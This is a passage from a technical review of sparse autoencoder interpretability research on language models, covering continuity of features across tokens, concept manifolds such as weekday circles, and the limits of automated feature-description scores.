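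The study also compared feature overlap with human ratings of typicality, in which a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlap between a category's features and its members' features was essentially uncorrelated with these ratings. The SAE is probably not the main cause, since similarity between the original activations did not match the ratings either. When Bolik and colleagues grouped words into categories, groupings based on the original activations usually agreed better with human categories than groupings based on the active features. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.43 with activations and 0.30 with features. For some of the Gemma SAEs, the features did slightly better than the activations.

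### Changes along a text

An SAE's training loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each token, and none of them compares neighbouring tokens. Lubana and colleagues point out that this amounts to an assumption about language. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes, given the activations, if one assumes in advance that

P(z(1), …, z(T)) ∝ exp(−λR(z(1))) × … × exp(−λR(z(T))),

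where z(t) is the code for token t and R is the sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the values. Since the right-hand side is a product of separate terms, the code for one token is assumed to carry no information about the next. The number of active concepts is also assumed to follow the same distribution at every position.

Neither assumption holds for language model activations. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and that activations varied along more dimensions later in a text.

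This argument is about what training rewards, so it does not show that an SAE's codes must be erratic. A ReLU encoder may still give similar codes to neighbouring activations that are similar. But the codes of trained SAEs follow rapid changes in the activations more closely than slow ones. Lubana and colleagues split the activations along a text into a slow-changing and a fast-changing part with equal energy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the codes of three standard kinds of SAE scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part.

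Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to standard SAEs, predicts part of each activation from the preceding tokens and represents the remainder with a sparse code. The predicted part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow-changing part of the activations, and the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. In stories, tokens from the same event had similar predicted parts. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", the predicted part reflected the correct reading, in which "man" is a verb. But the sparsity penalty applies only to the remainder, so the predicted part may not be a short list of features, which makes it less suitable as a set of coordinates.

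The temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues uses a single sparse code. It reserves 20% of the features for high-level information. These features learn to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can, and the other features reconstruct the rest. An extra loss term makes the high-level codes of adjacent tokens similar to each other and different from those of other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the high-level features could minimize this term by staying constant.

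On the language model Gemma 2 2B, these high-level features had a smoothness score of 0.10 (lower is smoother), compared with 0.15 for the corresponding features of a Matryoshka SAE. The remaining features were less smooth (0.15 compared with 0.12), so the scores for the whole dictionaries were almost the same (0.13 and 0.14). The method therefore mainly separates smooth features from irregular ones, and makes the code as a whole only slightly smoother. This separation is still useful, because simple classifiers recognised a text's subject more accurately from a temporal SAE's features than from those of standard SAEs, with little or no loss in recognising parts of speech.

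The losses on other measures were small. The temporal SAE explained as much variance as the Matryoshka SAE or one percentage point less. Its automated interpretation score was the same on Gemma 2 2B and slightly lower on Pythia-160M (0.81, compared with 0.83 and 0.85 for two standard SAEs). Rewarding smoothness over longer distances has a clearer trade-off. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the previous one, accuracy at identifying a token's source text rose by 0.11, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10.

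In a text made by joining four unrelated passages, some high-level features also continued to fire after the passage that activated them had ended. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model was retaining earlier context. Training for persistence may instead make features fire too readily. Replacing the earlier passage would help to decide between these explanations, since a feature that responds to retained context should then stop firing.

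The independence argument also applies to images, where neighbouring patches often show the same object. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) measures how smoothly a feature's value varies from patch to patch and tests an SAE with a separate set of smooth features.

### Do feature values need to be graded?

The first kind of continuity assumes that a feature's value means more than "on" or "off", and some researchers prefer not to rely on this. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, presents a method for finding concepts in economic texts that records only whether each feature is active, on the grounds that researchers do not yet understand well what the size of the value means. Carlson still finds the values useful for describing features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also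 matches features to concepts by whether the features are active, and it penalises features that encode different concepts at different values. Its concept labels are yes-or-no, so it can't show whether values track the strength of a concept.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs whose feature values can only be 0 or 1, because many ordinary features are interpretable only at high values. The binary features were easier to interpret, but the reconstruction error was larger, so the graded values had been carrying information about the activation. The binary SAEs also had more features that fired extremely often and had no clear meaning. After Quirke and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, the graded features were slightly more interpretable than the binary ones.

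Feature values can rank inputs correctly even when their sizes are misleading. For example, the L1 penalty shrinks values, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes. With a single direction and λ = 1, strengths of 0.3, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The order stays the same, but the weakest case is no longer detected, and the strongest is now three times the middle one instead of twice. This is a reason to test for rank correlation rather than proportionality.

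The best evidence for on/off features comes from a model of 3D shapes. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou et al., 2025) trained an SAE on Dora-VAE, which compresses and reconstructs shapes. Most features were active in stripes along one axis, so each indicated a region, even though position is continuous and three graded features would be enough to represent it. In each of 848,000 experiments on 53,000 objects, the researchers then removed one feature in steps of 5%. Typically, the reconstruction error rose slowly, then quickly over a short range, then levelled off. The change was most abrupt for the features with the largest effects. When the researchers removed a position feature, parts of the shape disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding along the axis.

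The stripes alone are weak evidence, because an SAE that allows only about eight active features per point might itself divide a smooth range into regions. The abrupt response is stronger evidence because it comes from the model's own decoder. But it shows on/off behaviour in only one model, and Miao and colleagues leave text and images for future work.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reasonably proposes that an explanation should account for a feature's strength or show that the strength doesn't matter. The researchers tested the second option in specially trained sparse models by restricting each internal unit to two values and measuring how well the model still did its task. Two values did not seem to be enough for some units. One unit took three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, while the values of others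 grew steadily through the text.

Whether a feature needs graded values therefore depends on the concept and on the explanation. A feature for Arabic text may reasonably be on or off, but a feature for disappointment needs graded values if the explanation compares mild with bitter disappointment.

### A test protocol

A researcher can test the features in an explanation by first deciding which results would count as failure, then making several kinds of edit. The table uses the "disappointment" feature as an example.

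| Edit | Expected result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the review | The feature stays active at a similar value | It drops out more often than after random edits of equal size, or too often for the explanation to hold across wordings |
| Vary the strength, from "slightly" to "bitterly" disappointing | The value rises with human ratings | The rank correlation is no better than with shuffled ratings |
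| Add a compatible detail, such as the colour of the plates | The feature stays active, and others may join it | It drops out as often as when the edit removes the disappointment |
| Reverse the meaning with "not" | The feature weakens or switches off | It changes no more than under paraphrase |
| Join two passages on different topics | The code changes most around the join | It changes as much within the passages as at the join |

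The first control is to compare the original activations. If a review and its paraphrase have very different activations, the model represents them differently, and the SAE codes may correctly reflect that. If the activations are close but the codes are far apart, the dictionary causes the discrepancy. Plotting the distance between codes against the distance between activations separates these cases.

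As a second control, the researcher adds a random vector to the review's activation, with the same length as the difference between the activations of the review and its paraphrase. If the feature drops out equally often in both cases, the code is fragile in general, but if it drops out more often under paraphrase, the feature is especially sensitive to wording. Random vectors alone are a weak control because, in a high-dimensional space, most of them are nearly perpendicular to any given feature's direction and barely change its score. Differences between the activations of unrelated texts, rescaled to the same length, are a stronger control.

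When a feature fails, the researcher should check whether another feature replaced it. If one with a similar decoder direction became active, the two may together represent one concept, and the researcher can repeat the test on the sum of their values. If no similar feature replaced it and the activation barely changed, the explanation holds only for the original wording.

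## Can separate features describe a concept that varies continuously?

When a small change in a text switches one feature off and a similar one on, the two may cover neighbouring parts of a single concept. Concepts such as temperature, size, position and date take many values, with an order and distances between them. When only that value changes in a text, the model's activation often traces out a curve or surface, which researchers call a concept manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted several of these in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Ages and temperatures lay roughly along lines, days of the week around a circle, years along a helix and colours on a curved surface. They concede that the word "manifold" is partly a hope, since no one yet knows whether real activations meet the mathematical definition.

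A feature's decoder direction spans a single line, so one feature can represent a concept that only grows stronger or weaker. It can't represent a circle, which takes up two dimensions even though a single number, the angle, is enough to specify any point on it.

### Circles for days and months

The best-known examples come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped the SAE features of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the similarity of their decoder directions, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In both models, the reconstructions for days of the week lay around one circle and those for months around another, both in calendar order.

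Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are independent or never occur together. By this definition, "breed of dog" might reduce to separate features, because a dog has only one breed. Real activations satisfy the definition only to a degree, so they scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on how closely each group fits it. The groups for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively.

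To find out whether models compute with these circles, they used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 day prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation on the day's token to the point

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)),

where a is the number of the day. They then moved this point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the pattern of answers suggested that Mistral reads the day from the angle. The plane that came from the SAE features worked nearly as well as a fitted one. It raised the new answer's score above the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58.

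Finding a circle in a model does not by itself show that the model uses it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months but got only 8 of the 49 day prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts right. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that the language model OLMo-2-7B forms the geometry of numbers and months long before it can move from one number or month to the next.

### Are there values between the days?

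Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation slightly towards Monday, and "very late" moves it towards Wednesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) recommends steering along such curves, based partly on experiments with weekdays and months.

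Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute the continuous reading of the weekday circle. When they moved an early-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at an even speed, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Steering near the output gave a smoother response. Time of day shifted the activation along the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving the activation towards the next day barely changed the hour that the model predicted for a train, whereas moving it equally far outside the plane changed the hour by one to two. In ordinary web text, too, the activations clustered around the seven days.

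Seven separate features, one for each day of the week, could be a fair list of the states the model distinguishes, although the list would leave out their order. Other concepts may be more continuous than days of the week. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activation step by step between the average activations for different temperatures, the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm" changed smoothly.

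### Two codes for one circle

Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius 1, that an SAE has n decoder directions evenly spaced around it, and that only one feature is active on each point. If the nearest direction is at an angle θ from the point, the best feature value is cos θ and the squared error is sin² θ. The worst points lie midway between two directions, where θ = π/n, so

worst squared error = sin²(π/n).

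The error is 0.146 for 8 directions and 0.038 for 16. Doubling the number of features cuts it to roughly a quarter, but no finite number removes it entirely.

If two features can be active at once, the four directions (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1) are enough to represent every point on the circle exactly. For example, the point at 30° has the code (0.87, 0.5, 0, 0), and the point at 120° has the code (0, 0.87, 0.5, 0).

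The first code is easier to read one feature at a time. If the circle represents the months, each of 12 features could have a month's name as its description. But a list of these features doesn't show how they are related, for example that December is next to January. The four-direction code keeps the geometry, because its values together give the angle, but its features are harder to name. One that points towards January is active from November to March, most strongly in January, and its value means little without the other three.

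### Spanning and tiling in trained SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues define what it would take for an SAE to capture a manifold. A small, fixed group of features S must reconstruct every point x on the manifold to within a chosen error ε:

‖x − the sum, over features i in S, of zᵢ(x)vᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The group can have no more features than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a circle. The group then spans the manifold. This limit is slightly too strict for real SAEs because their feature values can't be negative, so a circle centred on the decoder's offset needs at least three directions.

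The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish a clean form, shattering, from a redundant one, dilution.

| Pattern | Size of the group | Features active on one point | Pairs active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | No more than the dimensions occupied | The whole group | All |
| Shattering | Much larger | One or very few | Almost none |
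| Dilution | Much larger | Several, changing gradually along the manifold | Those for the same region |

They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data in which each activation was the sum of points from four of 48 known manifolds, such as circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with an intermediate number of active features. When fewer features were active, unrelated manifolds shared them, and when more were active, many redundant features covered each manifold.

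They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each manifold, they selected the most useful features one by one and measured how much of the manifold's variation these features explained together. The explained variation kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so no compact group of features had captured it. The features mostly showed dilution, covering overlapping local regions of the manifold.

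Most SAEs represented years with features for the last digit, which peaked every ten years, and features for the decade. Like decimal notation, this code is readable but can misrepresent how close two years are. For example, 1989 and 1990 are adjacent but differ in both decade and last digit.

A good reconstruction therefore preserves the manifold, but someone reading features one at a time would probably miss it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains some disappointing SAE results, including brittle steering, because adding one feature's direction pushes the activation off the manifold. This is plausible, but their experiments do not show how much of the brittleness it causes.

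### Why a concept splits into many features

A circle needs ever more features as the permitted error shrinks, if only one can be active at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Suppose a concept's activations have length t and lie in a space of d dimensions, and that at most k features can be active, with k smaller than d. Keeping the error at every point below ε then requires at least

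N = C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

features, where C does not depend on ε. For one active feature and an error of a tenth of the activation's length, the power term is 10 when d = 2, 1,000 when d = 4 and 100,000 when d = 6. Allowing two active features reduces the last of these to 100. Once k reaches d, a set of d perpendicular directions is enough, or 2d if values can't be negative.

The proof compares areas on a sphere. Any k directions can approximate only the points in a thin band, whose area is proportional to (ε/t)^(d − k). N directions yield at most kN^k such bands, which together must cover the concept's activations.

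The exponential result requires the activations to fill a whole patch of the sphere, varying in every available direction around some point. A circle meets this condition within its plane, but a curve that winds through six dimensions does not. Directions placed every 2ε along such a curve can cover it, so the number needed grows only with the curve's length divided by the error. The result therefore matters for concepts that vary in many independent ways, and much less for dates or temperatures.

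The L1 penalty can cause splitting even when the number of active features is unlimited. As with the "green circle" direction, one diagonal feature can replace two others and lower the sum of the feature values. With n directions evenly spaced around the circle, the largest sum required to reconstruct a point exactly is 1/cos(π/n). This is 1.41 for four directions, 1.08 for eight and 1.02 for sixteen, so each round of splitting lowers the sum by less than the one before.

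Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, in two or more dimensions, adding an in-between direction to a set of perpendicular ones can lower the loss in this way. They assume that activations cover the sphere evenly, that the encoder finds the best code for each activation, and that the penalty is not too large. The proof does not apply to TopK, which has no penalty on values. TopK may still encourage splitting, because describing the month with one feature instead of two leaves a place for another concept.

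Experiments on artificial circles partly support this account. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty kept reducing their loss slightly by tiling a circle with dozens of features, which uses up dictionary width. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the improvement stopped early. The day and month activations that Engels and colleagues found vary in this way, so real SAEs may benefit less from tiling than the perfect-circle experiment suggests, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

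### The geometry that each kind of SAE assumes

The selection rule also affects which shapes an SAE can represent with single features. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activation space where a feature can be active. A feature can mark exactly one concept only if this region fits the concept's activations.

| SAE | Where a feature is active | What this assumes about concepts |
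|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | In a range of directions where its score beats most others | Concepts differ in direction, and all need the same number of features |
| SpaDE, their own design | Near a stored point | Concepts are far apart |

They tested the first assumption with clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. They scored features by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that no line could separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters.

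A second experiment used five clusters, with dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other SAEs adjusted the number of active features to the cluster. If a layer represents both a simple on/off concept and a concept with many dimensions, a single k is unlikely to suit both.

SpaDE has its own weakness when concepts add together. Suppose an activation is the sum of a day and a colour. A stored point near it represents a combination, such as "Tuesday and red", so seven days and seven colours could require 49 points instead of 14 directions. Bhalla and colleagues prove that, in this situation, such points can't lie close to the manifolds of the individual concepts. On Llama's activations, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one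 another, and they do not present SpaDE as the best choice in general.

So a failure to find a feature for a concept may reflect the type of SAE. Training a second type on the same activations is a useful check, though two types built on the same assumption, such as ReLU and JumpReLU, can miss the same concept.

### Groups of features as the unit

If the geometry belongs to a group of features, one remedy is to explain the group as a whole. Dalili and Mahdavi train an SAE that divides its features into groups, keeps the few groups with the largest overall activity, and lets every feature in a selected group take any value, positive or negative. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) similarly uses blocks of several dimensions to represent concepts in vision models.

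The months in Mistral 7B show the benefit of grouping features. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features of a standard SAE and 8 groups from their grouped SAE that responded to month names. The 12 features that contributed most to representing months made up 28% of the standard SAE's activity on these names, while the top 2 groups made up 67% of the groups' activity. Within the main group, the average positions of the months formed a complete ring in calendar order. On GPT-2, the grouped SAE had less feature absorption than standard SAEs with the same budget, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

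The larger drawback is that groups are harder to interpret than single features. A person can check a single feature's description, such as "mentions of March", against a list of examples. To interpret a group, they need a description of what it represents, a map from positions to meanings and some evidence that the map holds between the labelled points. Rotating the axes within a group changes every value without changing the reconstruction, so the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Plots help in two or three dimensions but not in six. Groups can also be too broad. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, so a reader who knew it was active would learn only that the text was about time.

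Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what is being explained. A March feature is enough to show that a model detected the word "March". Explaining how the model calculated that four months after January is May requires the order of the months, which a list of month features doesn't contain. A reasonable compromise is to name the position in words, such as "month: between March and April", and keep the group's values for the calculations.

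It is unclear how many concepts need this treatment. Bhalla and colleagues consider manifolds ubiquitous, but Engels and colleagues found few interpretable ones other than those for calendar concepts, and could not tell whether their method had missed others.

### Testing a suspected manifold

A researcher who notices several features that respond to different temperatures should first vary the temperature in a fixed sentence and plot the original activations. If these don't form an ordered line or curve, there is little reason to expect the features to form one.

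The next step is to find the whole group. Engels and colleagues clustered features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which worked for days and months. It can fail, because features for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on the top three features each for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity did not separate the three groups clearly, but two measures of which features are active together did. One of these was the Ising model, borrowed from physics. It sets sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, and fits

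P(s) ∝ exp(the sum, over pairs, of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + the sum, over features, of hᵢsᵢ).

hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive when features i and j tend to be active together, given all the others, and negative when they tend to exclude each other. Either sign can indicate a shared manifold, even a negative one, since the tiles of a shattered curve are rarely active at once. This method recovered the temperature and colour groups without labels, and found an unexpected group that tracked uncertainty in scientific measurements. Most trained SAEs show dilution, where the signs are mixed and the method works less well.

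The researcher can then plot each feature's value against temperature. If the features tile the temperature range, they peak at different temperatures, and neighbouring ones overlap. Shuffling the temperature labels should destroy this order. Reconstructing the activations from this group of features alone should recover the original curve, and repeating this with fewer features shows how few are needed.

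The last step is to move the activation along the curve and check whether the output changes to match. Moving it in a straight line is a poor substitute, because the line can pass through points far from any normal activation. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day's activation lies. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model's predictions started out following a normal distribution with a mean of 300. Steering in a straight line towards a mean of 700 made the predictions far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while steering along the curve preserved the shape of the distribution.

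The controls are movements of the same length off the curve and in random directions. The researcher should also steer at an early layer, where Gupta and colleagues saw the weekday steps most clearly, and look for real texts whose activations fall between the labelled points. If there are none and the output changes in steps, separate features with their order noted describe the concept better than a continuous coordinate.

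## How much of the dictionary can be interpreted, and how much needs to be?

An explanation needs a description of every feature, or group of features, that it uses. Tens of thousands of descriptions are too many to write and check by hand, so researchers leave most of this work to language models. Some features will still lack a reliable description, so the requirement is only that the dictionary be partly interpretable. Whether a figure such as "80% of features are interpretable" meets this requirement depends on what the test measures and how researchers count the features.

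### Automated interpretation

In automated interpretation, a researcher collects passages on which a feature is active and asks a language model, the explainer, to describe what they have in common. A second model, the judge, then uses the description to predict how the feature behaves on a set of test passages. The description's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested feature descriptions in a typical way. They showed the language model GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly, and it wrote a short description such as "math expressions". A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then read 100 test passages and predicted from the description alone whether each would activate the feature. Fifty of the passages activated it, at varying strengths, and the other fifty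 were random passages that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

Other versions give the judge a different task. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes detection, fuzzing and simulation, and Zhang and Wang introduced ranking.

| Test | The judge's task | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide which passages contain tokens that activate the feature | Accuracy or AUROC |
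| Fuzzing | Decide whether the tokens marked in a passage are ones that activate the feature | Accuracy or AUROC |
| Simulation | Predict the feature's value on each token | Correlation with the actual values |
| Ranking | Put three passages in order of the feature's value | Share of triples in exactly the right order |

AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. In the ranking test, a judge that guesses gets one triple in six right.

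The choice of test passages can determine a description's score. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of passages will probably mention neither. The description "mentions of Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because the judge correctly predicts that the feature is inactive everywhere. Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages avoids this problem.

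Detection and fuzzing also ignore how strongly a feature is active. Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial features and gave each a correct description and a false one that swapped the feature's medium and high values. Ranking favoured the correct description for all 80, while the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. An explanation may rely on a "disappointment" feature having a higher value for bitter reviews than for mild ones, but a good detection score is no evidence that it does.

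None of the four tests changes the feature, so a high score is no evidence of behavioural relevance.

### Precision and sensitivity

A description such as "references to coffee" can fail in two ways. The feature may be active when the text has nothing to do with coffee, or inactive when the text is about coffee. Precision and sensitivity (another name for recall) measure these failures separately:

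precision = P(concept present | feature active)

sensitivity = P(feature active | concept present)

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes two coffee features in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One, automatically described as "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the token "coff". The other, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was more precise. Its activation rose steadily over four sets of sentences increasingly close to the topic, and it worked in German and Japanese, but it missed some coffee terms, including "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema".

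Precision is sometimes poor because the feature was badly described. One feature had the description "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" but was just as active on a photographer's exposure settings. Ronge and colleagues note that the feature may combine several concepts or that the explainer may have described it badly. A simpler description, "the word 'exposure'", would fit the reported activations. When a description fails a test, it is therefore worth trying another before calling the feature uninterpretable.

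The usual scores measure precision much better than sensitivity. Suppose a description fits 45 of 50 active passages and 5 of 50 inactive ones, for an accuracy of 90%, and the feature is active on one passage in 1,000. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the description would fit about 90 of the 100 active passages and 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones. The feature's precision is 90%, but its sensitivity is below 1%, because it is active on only 90 of the roughly 10,080 passages that fit its description.

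A description can score perfectly and still fit many passages where the feature is inactive. If it fits none of 50 random inactive passages, it could still fit up to about 6% of all inactive passages (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For a rare feature, that would be far more passages than the feature is active on. Measuring sensitivity properly requires many texts that contain the concept, and random sampling seldom provides them.

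### A direct test of sensitivity

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, solved this problem by having a language model write the texts. They searched two million tokens for passages that activated a feature and kept 15 short excerpts, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They then had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like these excerpts. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate the feature.

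The method doesn't use feature descriptions, so a bad description can't make a good feature look insensitive. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

They first applied the test to an SAE with about one million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity, but the correlation between sensitivity and the automated interpretation score was only 0.24. Of 1,347 features with an interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Poor sensitivity was therefore uncommon among these features, but a high interpretation score did not rule it out.

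A low result could also mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts. To check this, human annotators compared texts with a feature's original excerpts without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of real texts that did activate it.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Across 29 SAEs for the same layer, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with one million. Smaller SAEs of seven types showed the same trend, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce the problems of large dictionaries. One likely cause is feature absorption, because a larger dictionary has more specific features that can activate in place of general ones.

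These averages are probably too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples and features that often switched off when they shortened the surrounding text. This removed 51% of the features they sampled at a width of 65,000 and 79% at one million, so the reported decline compares different fractions of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues also found that SAEs with a higher L0 (more active features) had slightly more sensitive features, whereas Huang and colleagues found that allowing more active features made rare ones less likely to stay active when text was paraphrased. The exclusions may help explain this conflict, since the features that switch off in a shorter context may be the same ones that switch off under paraphrase, and only Huang and colleagues kept them.

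Sensitivity matters most when an explanation relies on a feature being inactive. Suppose a "harmful request" feature has 95% precision and 50% sensitivity. When it is active, the request is probably harmful, but when it is inactive, that is only weak evidence that the request is harmless, because the feature misses half of harmful requests.

### Why a share of features misleads

Researchers usually sample features at random, score them and report the average score or the share that pass. This counts every feature equally, but an SAE does not use its features equally. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input:

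dominance of feature i on input x = zᵢ(x) / (z₁(x) + z₂(x) + … + zₘ(x)).

In a benchmark of more than 600 SAEs, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and the top thirty supplied 13.0%. In some SAEs, the top ten supplied over 30%. Ten features are 0.06% of a dictionary of 16,384, so at the median they supply more than a hundred times what they would if all features contributed equally. A random sample of 200 features from that dictionary would probably include none of these ten.

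Zhang and Wang then divided each dictionary into quarters by average dominance and ran the ranking test on features from each quarter. The table shows the percentage of triples that the judge ordered correctly.

| SAE type | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant quarter minus the average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 69.9 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.6 | −5.1 |
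| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 66.5 | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | 72.3 | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | 62.1 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 60.6 | +1.7 |

BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a batch of inputs, so the number of active features can vary between inputs. P-anneal gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training until it resembles a count of active features. Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active.

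Zhang and Wang write in their abstract that the most dominant features are "systematically less interpretable", which is stronger than the table supports. The average gap is small, with 61.8% for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. About a third of the SAEs have no such gap, and the Gated and JumpReLU types have none on average. Zhang and Wang suggest that the default settings left too many features active in those two types. They also found that JumpReLU had the largest gap on artificial data, where they controlled sparsity directly. The abstract also describes dominant features as contributing most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only their share of the code.

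The gap itself seems real. It persisted when Zhang and Wang asked for longer descriptions, compared features that were active equally often, and swapped the explainer and judge models. It also appeared in artificial data with known concepts, where the scoring used no language model.

Weighting by activation has a modest effect on a typical overall score. For BatchTopK, the average over the four quarters is 65.9%. If the most dominant quarter supplied 80% of the activation, the weighted average would be about 62.7%. Weighting matters more for individual inputs, where a few undescribed features may supply much of the activation.

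Dominant features were also more redundant. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (features with nearly the same decoder direction) as the average active feature. A list of tested features can therefore include nearly the same direction several times.

### A coverage calculation

Suppose 80% of a dictionary's features have descriptions that passed a test. A restaurant review activates 40 features, of which 32 have tested descriptions and eight do not, so the share is 80% for this input too. The relevant quantity, however, is

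tested share of activation = (sum of the values of tested features) / (sum of the values of all active features).

Suppose the values of the 40 active features add up to 100, with the 32 tested features supplying 55 and the eight untested features supplying 45. The average value is then 1.7 for a tested feature and 5.6 for an untested one. An explanation that lists every tested feature describes four out of five active features but covers only 55% of the activation in the code.

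A sum of values can still overstate the tested features' share, because many small contributions in different directions produce a shorter vector than a few large ones with the same sum. Suppose the decoder directions have length one and are perpendicular, and the values are equal within each group. The squared length is then 32 × 1.72² ≈ 95 for the tested part and 8 × 5.63² ≈ 253 for the untested part. By squared length, which matches how researchers compute reconstruction error, the tested features account for only 27% of the total.

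Real decoder directions overlap, so a researcher should calculate this figure from the vectors by reconstructing the activation from the tested features alone and measuring how much of its variation the reconstruction explains. Neither percentage measures how much the features contribute to the model's answer, since a feature with a small value can have a large effect on it.

### SAEs trained on random models

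The meaning of a coverage figure also depends on how much passing the test shows about a feature. Heap and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, so that the models had learned nothing, and then training SAEs on their activations. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and judge.

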